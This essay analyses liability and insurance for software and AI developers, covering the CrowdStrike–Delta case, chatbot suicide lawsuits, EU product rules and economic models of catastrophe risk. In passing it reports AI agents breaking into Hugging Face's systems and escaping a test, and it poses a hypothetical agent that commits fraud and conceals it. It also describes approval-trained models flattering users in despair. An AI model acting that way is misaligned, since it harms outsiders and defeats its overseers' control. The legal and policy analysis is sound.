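More recently, courts have applied similar reasoning to software on its own. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling, and parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued its maker, Snap. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the case, because the parents were complaining about Snap's own design and not about anyone's message. The court did not decide whether Snap was liable, but its ruling gave later plaintiffs a model for suing over a product's design rather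 than its content.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The biggest recent test of the rules on financial loss came after 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its Falcon software, crashing more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. Stempel (2025), in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, reports that Delta put the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million it saved on fuel.

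CrowdStrike may not be responsible for all of that. Other airlines recovered faster, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta for running outdated systems and refusing help. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court for breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and strict liability for a defective product, among other claims. Delta later withdrew the product claim (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*), so the judge never had to decide whether CrowdStrike's Falcon software is a product.

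CrowdStrike relied on its 2022 contract with Delta, which limits the companies' liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. It argued that Delta could sue only for breach of that contract, and it did not try to have the breach-of-contract claim dismissed, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expected the contract to cap any damages in the "single-digit millions of dollars". If he is right, Delta can recover at most about 2 percent of its net loss.

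In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed three more of Delta's claims to go ahead. The first is computer trespass, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike knowingly installed the update on Delta's machines after Delta had opted out of automatic updates. The second is a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike fraudulently promised not to create an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. The third is gross negligence, which in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have caught the error by testing the update on a single computer. This claim could allow Delta to recover more than the cap, since Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse gross negligence.

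However, the judge found Delta's general arguments about the economic loss rule unpersuasive. She described both companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule. Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it can't succeed, so her decision to let the claims proceed doesn't mean she thought they would win.

The passengers had made no such agreement with CrowdStrike, and some of them sued it. Jack Murphy wanted compensation for petrol and wear on his car, and Jennie Aguayo said she had lost wages and suffered chest pains. The judge dismissed their case under the Airline Deregulation Act, which blocks state-law claims that relate to airline services (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025). He reasoned that if security companies had to pay for disrupted flights, they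 would probably charge airlines more. The appeals court upheld the dismissal without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, Fifth Circuit, 2026).

This outcome depended on a statute about airlines, which would not stop a claim by, say, customers of a bank whose computers crashed. The economic loss rule might well stop that claim. The airline statute also makes an exception for people physically injured by the operation of an aircraft, a distinction courts draw elsewhere too.

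CrowdStrike and Delta were still gathering evidence for their case in June 2026, when CrowdStrike published a quarterly report. The company had offered settlements to some other customers, but it called the total immaterial and expected its insurers to pay all of it. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, lists outage-related expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million and $117.7 million over two financial years. Another $18.1 million in the following quarter brought the total to about $196 million.

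That is less than half of what Delta alone says it lost, and much of it is fees for lawyers and other professionals. Nearly two years after the outage, none of the lawsuits in CrowdStrike's report had led to an award against the company. Courts had dismissed the cases brought by passengers and investors, and Delta's case was still far from a verdict.

### Chatbots as products

AI developers also use long terms of service, and the economic loss rule protects them as it protects CrowdStrike. But the best-known lawsuits against them concern deaths, where neither protection helps them much.

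Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for her complaints about the ideas expressed in it. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

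Judge Conway's distinction works well for an age check, which is separate from anything a character says. It is harder to apply when the alleged defect is the way a model talks. Suppose a developer trains a model on users' approval and it learns to agree with people, including people in despair. The tendency to agree comes from the design but appears only in what the model says.

A case against OpenAI raises this difficulty. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its design was defective. OpenAI denied responsibility. It replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. It also cited a clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk. This is the software industry's traditional defence.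 Timberline used it against a construction company that had lost money, but courts are much less willing to accept it when someone has died.

Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must still prove a defect, and American law treats manufacturing and design defects differently. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A design defect, such as glass that is too thin, is present in every bottle. Since 1998, when the American Law Institute published influential guidance for judges, many courts have decided design defect cases by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. They usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. As Hyperdimensional explains, this makes liability for design defects more like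 negligence than strict liability.

States differ in the details. California, where the Raine case is, also lets some plaintiffs win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If a plaintiff there proves that a product's design caused the injury, the company has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Every copy of a program is the same, so a fault in software usually looks like a design defect. A trained model is harder to classify because nobody wrote its behaviour. If a developer publishes a rule that its model must never encourage suicide and the model does so anyway, a plaintiff could argue that the answer departs from the intended design, as a cracked bottle does. The developer would reply that the model worked as it was trained to, and that occasional bad answers are a known limitation of the design. If courts accepted the plaintiff's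 argument, developers would be strictly liable for many of their models' worst answers.

If they accept the developer's, a jury will have to compare designs. It might have to decide whether ChatGPT should end a conversation when a user mentions suicide. That could save some people, but it could also cut off a novelist working on a scene or someone who has nobody else to talk to. Under the "product liability" that Sacks prefers to regulation, the jury would decide this after a death, based on one family's case.

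### Google's summaries in Germany

False statements can also harm people, and product liability was not designed to deal with them. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows with search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

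An American court had been more receptive to warnings the year before. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. OpenAI's case would have been weaker if thousands of people had read and believed the statement, so the two courts may disagree less than the outcomes suggest.

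The German court's reasoning would also matter under Section 230. A traditional search engine shows people what others have written, whereas an AI summary is new text written by Google's system. Schneier argues that a company should be as responsible for its AI's words as for those of a human writer it hired. A Canadian tribunal had already taken a similar view in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a customer a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

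Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but a company operating at that scale will sometimes defame people even if its error rate is very low. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries falsely called him a sex offender.

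### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, while American judges are working out that question case by case. The directive's preamble expressly includes AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. Constantin presents it as Europe's version of the choice Sacks recommends, but Sacks was defending existing American law, and the directive goes considerably further.

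A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Liability is strict. The company remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It can't use a licence to exclude or limit its liability.

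The directive is much less generous about who can claim and for what. Only individuals can use it, not companies, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. The contrast with American law depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm caused by defective software | Usual position in the United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| An airline loses revenue | It can sue for breach of contract, subject to any cap | Not covered |
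| A stranded passenger pays for a hotel | The economic loss rule usually blocks a tort claim | Not covered |
| A home user loses family photographs | The licence usually limits any claim | Covered, and the licence can't cap the damages |
| A user develops a psychiatric illness but has no physical injury | Recovery is difficult, and the rules vary by state | Covered if a doctor would recognise the illness |
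| A user suffers a physical injury | Product liability, if the court regards the software as a product | Covered |

So the directive would have done little for the victims of the CrowdStrike outage, but it might do a good deal for a user harmed by a chatbot, because it helps the user prove what went wrong inside the system, which is the hardest part of such a case.

The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product's technical or scientific complexity would still make her case excessively difficult to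 prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

It also has a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. A company isn't liable if, while the product was under its control, scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers will be tempted to use it because they don't fully understand their own models. But the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company didn't, and testers often find bad behaviour without understanding its cause.

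Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who publishes a program. If a company builds that program into something it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for any defect in the program. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a business that publishes a model's weights for free while selling access to the same model, since the free copy may well be part of its commercial activity.

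In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue for negligence under national law. It would have given victims access to evidence and let courts presume a link between a developer's fault and what its AI did. It could have helped people with claims that the product directive leaves out, such as those for discrimination or a business's losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

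The incidents with AI agents in 2026 revived the subject. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave individuals and businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets the Commission fine developers, but a fine doesn't compensate a company whose systems an agent has broken into.

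### Which liability the comparison needs

American software makers have mostly risked liability when their code injured someone. When it only cost people money, the law let them limit or escape liability. If the harms of software have been tolerable, liability is not much of the reason, and those who defend the comparison between AI and software have to choose which part of it to keep.

Martin Casado, the investor who opposed California's SB 1047, wanted to keep liability limited. He was right that making developers liable would depart from decades of software policy. His position is consistent, but it relies almost entirely on reputation, competition and later repair to keep AI developers careful.

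Sacks wants to rely partly on liability. He could say that he meant to copy only software companies' freedom to release their products, and that AI companies should be as liable as other manufacturers when their products hurt people. This is also a consistent position, and *Garcia* suggests that some courts may be willing to adopt it without new legislation. But software's record is poor evidence for it, because software makers did not face the same liability as other manufacturers. Carmakers and drug companies do, but, as Kornbluh pointed out, they must also meet government standards.

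Ball takes a position between theirs. He would defend the liability wall for traditional software "tooth and nail", partly because he credits software with much of America's growth over the past two decades, but he isn't sure it should remain for AI. He suggests in the Hyperdimensional essay that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A florist might receive generous cover, while a hospital might have to bear more of the risk itself. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims. He intends this for ordinary harms and thinks catastrophic ones need a different approach.

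Contracts of this kind could serve a customer like Delta well. They are less suited to strangers, who take no part in negotiating them, although Ball suggests that they could include compensation for strangers. Hugging Face was such a stranger when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during testing. A developer can't use a customer's licence as a defence against a stranger, but the economic loss rule is an obstacle for a stranger whose losses are purely financial. A claim for computer trespass might avoid the rule, as Delta's has so far. But Delta could allege that CrowdStrike knowingly put the update on its computers, whereas a developer whose agents escape from a test can say that it never meant them to enter anyone's computers.

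## How liability and insurance affect precautions, and why very large harms escape them

If American courts removed all of these obstacles and made AI developers pay for every harm their systems cause, a developer would have good reason to prevent a $10 million accident. It would still have far too little reason to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

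### How much a firm will spend on safety

In the standard economic model of accidents, a firm decides how much to spend on precautions. Call this amount *x*. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *H*. The expected cost to society is then:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

The best level of spending on precautions minimizes the sum of that spending and the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. At that level, another dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that a firm under strict liability will choose this level without being told what it is, because it pays for both the precautions and the harm.

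But a firm can't lose more than its assets, *W*, so it actually minimises a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (*H* or *W*, whichever is smaller)

A firm is "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the full damages a court could award. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would cost him $30,000.

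Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion could spend $1 billion to improve the containment of the AI agents it tests, and that this would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.10 percent to 0.05 percent. The probabilities are invented, but the size of the harm is not absurd. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

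A precaution that costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of a $10 trillion harm by 0.05 percentage points saves society $5 billion in expectation. The firm has only $1.75 trillion to lose, so the precaution saves it only $0.875 billion in expectation, and it doesn't take it. It would if it were worth more than $2 trillion. A start-up worth $10 billion would save only $5 million.

If the developer can vary its spending on precautions continuously, it will stop spending when another dollar would still prevent about $5.70 of expected harm. Managers looking after their shareholders' money would make this choice without being reckless or mistaken.

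Market value is a reasonable measure of what shareholders can lose, but victims could collect much less. Much of a technology company's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make, and they may no longer expect those profits after a catastrophe. A company can also put assets beyond victims' reach. *Strategic judgment proofing*, a 2006 article, describes an entrepreneur who borrows from secured lenders because they are paid before accident victims in bankruptcy.

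The cap on losses can also affect whether a firm takes on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. If the utility had to bear the whole risk, it might not build the plant. Similarly, a developer may train or run a model that it would have avoided if it had to bear the full cost of a disaster.

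### Why negligence can work better than strict liability

The developer in the example declines the $1 billion precaution under strict liability. It would take the precaution if it were liable only for negligence and a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care. It would then spend $1 billion and have no liability, rather than face an expected loss of $1.75 billion (0.10 percent of $1.75 trillion).

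In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for negligence partly through the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then decide that it had been careful enough to avoid liability.

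This depends on courts being able to recognise a reasonable precaution. If our developer thinks a court is less than 57 percent likely to find it negligent for skipping the containment work, skipping is cheaper again. The chance could easily be that low for a new precaution that no other company has adopted. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* also finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money, as most AI safety work does, because a bankrupt firm would have lost the money anyway. But this matters little in the example, where bankruptcy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

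Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and the leading advocate of using liability to prevent AI catastrophes, thinks negligence is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have driven a smaller car. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil likewise expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, not whether they should have built the system at all.

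Ramakrishnan replies that courts can ask whether a product should exist at all. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He is probably right about what the law permits, but a jury would find it much harder to decide that a model used by millions of people should never have existed than that its developer skipped a test.

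### Shavell's conditions for choosing liability or regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought it broadly sensible that liability deals with most ordinary accidents while governments directly restrict activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm, so some of the four considerations may favor liability while others favor regulation.

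Liability has an advantage when firms understand their risks better than officials do, and AI developers know more about their models than any government does. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that liability doesn't require the government to know how to make a model safe, because it gives companies a reason to find out.

But a company's knowledge helps only if its estimate of the risk is roughly right. If our developer thinks the catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than it is, the precaution will seem worth only $50 million, even if the developer could pay for all the damage. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suspects a "winner's curse", in which the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. Liability can therefore draw on what developers know about familiar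 faults, but it's less reliable for dangers nobody has experienced.

Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, which a developer worth $1.75 trillion could in principle pay for. The largest developers are therefore judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) only for extraordinary harms, while smaller developers are judgment-proof for many more. Inability to pay is a strong reason to regulate the risk of catastrophes, but a weak reason to regulate every harm a frontier model might cause.

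If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Weil also counts disasters that leave survivors but destroy the legal system among the harms that liability can't reach. The company's owners would suffer in such disasters too, so they have a reason to be careful, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't add to it.

Many smaller harms also go unpunished. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Election interference may harm a whole country without giving any one person much of a claim. When a firm pays for only some of its harms, Shavell's remedy is to increase the damages. If one harm in four leads to a judgment, the court should award four times the loss. This works only if the court knows roughly how many cases go undetected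 and the firm can pay.

Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But it spends that money only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to inspect harmless products as well. This is a good reason not to inspect every payroll program and phone game, but a weak argument against inspecting frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

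Regulation can also be too weak to change a company's decision. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's frontier AI law caps financial penalties at $1 million. That is far too little to persuade our developer to spend $1 billion. An official who could delay the release would have more influence.

Shavell (1984) finds in a companion article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little, and liability is imperfect because some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay. A rule can set a minimum level of precaution for firms that liability doesn't deter, while liability gives other firms a reason to exceed it. This supports Marcus's complaint that people had presented a false choice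 between the two.

### Causation and misuse

Even when a victim knows which model was involved, she may struggle to prove what its developer did wrong. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous medical advice. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the test would have made a difference, perhaps by leading the developer to add a safeguard. Weil considers this a reason for strict liability, which would spare the victim that step.

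Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. For example, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the customer would have heeded a warning.

That doesn't help a victim who can't tell which model an attacker used. A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of what people do with it, but nobody keeps such records for open weights. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can therefore make releasing open weights less legally risky for the company, even though it is the more dangerous form of release. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury could decide that releasing the weights was careless.

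Another difficulty is that courts often excuse a manufacturer if a criminal misused its product in a way the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen. AI developers will find that defence hard to use, since many have publicly warned about misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable crimes.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for misuse because it could deprive honest people of useful tools. Suppose a thousand people ask a model for code that tests the security of a network, and one of them uses it to attack a hospital. A developer that has to pay for the damage may refuse all thousand requests. The developer receives only a small part of the benefit of secure networks, so it would refuse too often. Under negligence, a court can consider the benefit to everyone else before deciding whether the developer acted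 reasonably.

Sometimes nobody is clearly at fault. Weil imagines a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and conceals what it has done. The user couldn't have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer liable in such a case if a human who did the same thing would be liable. The bill would not apply if the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended the harm or could have foreseen it.

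### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Even with these changes, a court could not collect $10 trillion from the developer. In the example, the catastrophe accounts for $10 billion of expected harm before the developer takes any precaution, and the developer can expect to pay only $1.75 billion of it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, for which nobody could pay compensation.

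He proposes that a developer who causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse should also pay for these risks. A court would order the usual compensation and add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

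Suppose the $1 billion precaution also cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the developer must pay ordinary compensation for such accidents, the precaution saves it another $0.1 billion in expected payments. The total benefit to the developer is then $0.975 billion, which is still less than the precaution's cost, so the developer still declines.

The developer still does not count $4.125 billion of the $5 billion that society gains from the lower risk of catastrophe. Because the precaution reduces the chance of the smaller accident by one percentage point, the court would have to add $412.5 billion in punitive damages for each such accident to make up the difference. The precaution would then be worth $5.1 billion to the developer, the same as it is worth to society.

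American courts are unlikely to award anything like Weil's amount, which would be 41 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an equal amount in punitive damages.

| Punitive damages for each $10 billion accident | The most the developer would pay for the precaution |
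|---|---|
| None | $0.975 billion |
| $10 billion (equal to compensation) | $1.075 billion |
| $90 billion (nine times compensation) | $1.875 billion |
| $412.5 billion | $5.1 billion |

Even the lowest punitive award in the table would be enough to make the developer take this precaution, because the developer was already close to taking it. But if the precaution cost $2 billion, an award of nine times the compensation would not be enough, even though the benefit to society would still be much greater than the cost.

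Punitive damages face other obstacles besides the ratio. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Most of the people at risk in the catastrophes Weil describes wouldn't be. Weil also acknowledges in the AXRP interview that current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limits.

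The developer also has to be able to pay the award. A company worth $100 billion would go bankrupt long before paying $412.5 billion, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a cheap filter stops the $10 billion accidents but does nothing about the catastrophe. The developer would hurry to install it, because more than $400 billion is at stake in each accident. The precaution that costs $1 billion would then be worth only $0.875 billion to the developer, as it was at the start, so the developer would decline it again.

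Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how far preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk, so an accident that a superficial filter could prevent would carry a small penalty. The principle is right, but a jury would need a reliable account of how the two risks are connected, and AI researchers often don't have one. Weil says juries needn't be precise as long as their errors don't consistently favour one side.

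The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, nobody would have had a reason to sue before then.

### Whether liability discourages developers from finding risks

A developer would also badly want to hide a near miss that could cost $400 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that liability of any kind can discourage companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. If a developer discovers that its model can help with cyberattacks, future victims can use that finding to show that the model was capable of causing their losses and that the developer knew this, which could expose the developer to punitive damages.

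Testing can also protect a developer. In the Raine case, OpenAI defended itself partly by saying it had tested the model thoroughly before release. So a developer has a reason to run the tests a jury would expect and to avoid open-ended research that might reveal something worse. Ramakrishnan draws on experience with toxic chemicals and other dangerous products, not on evidence that AI developers have avoided particular tests. He shows that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is.

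He thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. If a chemical company doesn't study its solvent, a university laboratory can buy some and study it, but outsiders can't easily study an unreleased model.

Ramakrishnan identifies another way liability could make a company less careful. A developer that has already caused a ruinous accident might take greater risks while it waits for the verdict, because it hopes to earn enough to survive and has little left to lose if it causes another accident.

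Legislatures could reduce these problems by increasing damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or to hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas are worth considering but doubts they would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must give independent parties the power to check that they have. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging.

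Weil thinks disagreement about these dangers is a reason to prefer liability. Legislators have to agree roughly how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible safety rules, and experts don't agree. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because developers will pay little if AI turns out to be safe and a lot if it turns out to be dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated should therefore object less to liability than to an expensive licensing system.

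The argument that liability encourages precautions works well for harms that happen and that developers can pay for. It works less well for catastrophes, because a jury awarding punitive damages would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which experts disagree about. It also depends on what developers believe, because a company that thinks a catastrophe is impossible won't spend money to avoid liability for one.

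In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. But in the AXRP interview he says that some safety rules may be worthwhile, provided that a company can't use compliance with them as a defense against lawsuits. Ramakrishnan agrees that developers should remain liable, so they mainly disagree about how much safety liability can produce without someone inspecting the developers.

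### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes "shared residual liability" to make frontier developers inspect each other. If one developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from American insurance, where surviving insurers help pay the customers of one that has failed.

Suppose our developer has four rivals, each also worth $1.75 trillion. After the developer has lost everything, $8.25 trillion of damage remains, and the rivals could have to pay up to $7 trillion of that. The $1 billion precaution would reduce their expected bill by $3.5 billion, so they would gain by paying for it themselves or making the developer take it. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices, share safety tools and arrange outside audits. He suggests explicitly exempting this cooperation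 from antitrust law, much as Amodei requested in September 2026.

Sharing liability with rivals can make each company less careful about causing harm. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets, so the company has as much to lose as it would without sharing.

He would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using indicators such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These are easier to measure than how careful a company is, but they mostly reflect its size. Two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if only one had good safeguards.

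The pool could also shrink when victims need it most. A catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of all of them, so the four rivals might be worth much less than $7 trillion soon afterward. It would also be difficult to collect from a Chinese developer under an American statute. The proposal would provide more money and more scrutiny, but even the whole industry could be unable to pay for the damage in the worst outcomes.

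### How insurers can act as regulators

Insurers already price other people's risks, so they may be better placed than rival developers to supervise AI companies. An insurer that must pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect its customers, require particular safeguards, and charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them.

Trout gives several examples of insurers promoting precautions. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick, and later insurers paid to develop safety standards for electrical equipment. After the Second World War, car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but it didn't fund his research.

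Insurance can also make customers less careful because the insurer will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them, but can weaken them when insurers can't.

In the example, full insurance against the $10 trillion catastrophe would cost at least $10 billion (0.10 percent of $10 trillion). The developer wouldn't buy it voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $1.75 billion and most of the premium would protect other people. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can see that the developer has taken the precaution, the insurer can reduce the premium to $5 billion, and the developer will spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion. If the insurer can't tell, the premium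 stays the same, and the developer has no financial reason to take the precaution because the insurance also protects its own assets.

No insurer sells anything close to that much cover. In the AXRP interview, Weil says he understands insurance policies to cover at most about $10 billion. The fair price for $10 billion of cover against our catastrophe would be $10 million, or $5 million with the precaution. Because the precaution costs $1 billion, a $5 million discount won't persuade anyone to take it.

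An insurer could still have a large effect by refusing cover. If the law required developers to have insurance before operating, an insurer could demand the precaution before issuing a policy. It would then have much the same power as a licensing authority, except as a private company with its own money at risk.

### What cyber insurance achieved

The US government once hoped that insurers would improve software security in this way. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and other attacks. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts that officials expected insurers to learn from past claims which precautions worked and to offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year,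 while regulators took much longer to change their rules.

The cyber insurance market grew, but for years insurers did little to improve security. Many companies didn't report attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not how well. Most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might pay no less.

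Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Trout describes cases in which they supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's risk of paying a claim but not the risk of another attack. Ramakrishnan fears similar behaviour from AI developers.

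Trout thinks the industry has since improved. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication, where users need more than a password to log in. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

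Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers fell well short of what officials hoped for in 2012, though Trout is right that insurers eventually spread some useful precautions. The improvement took a long time. In 2022, ten years after officials had hoped insurers would collect information about cyberattacks, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the government. A similar delay would matter more for AI because models change so much each year.

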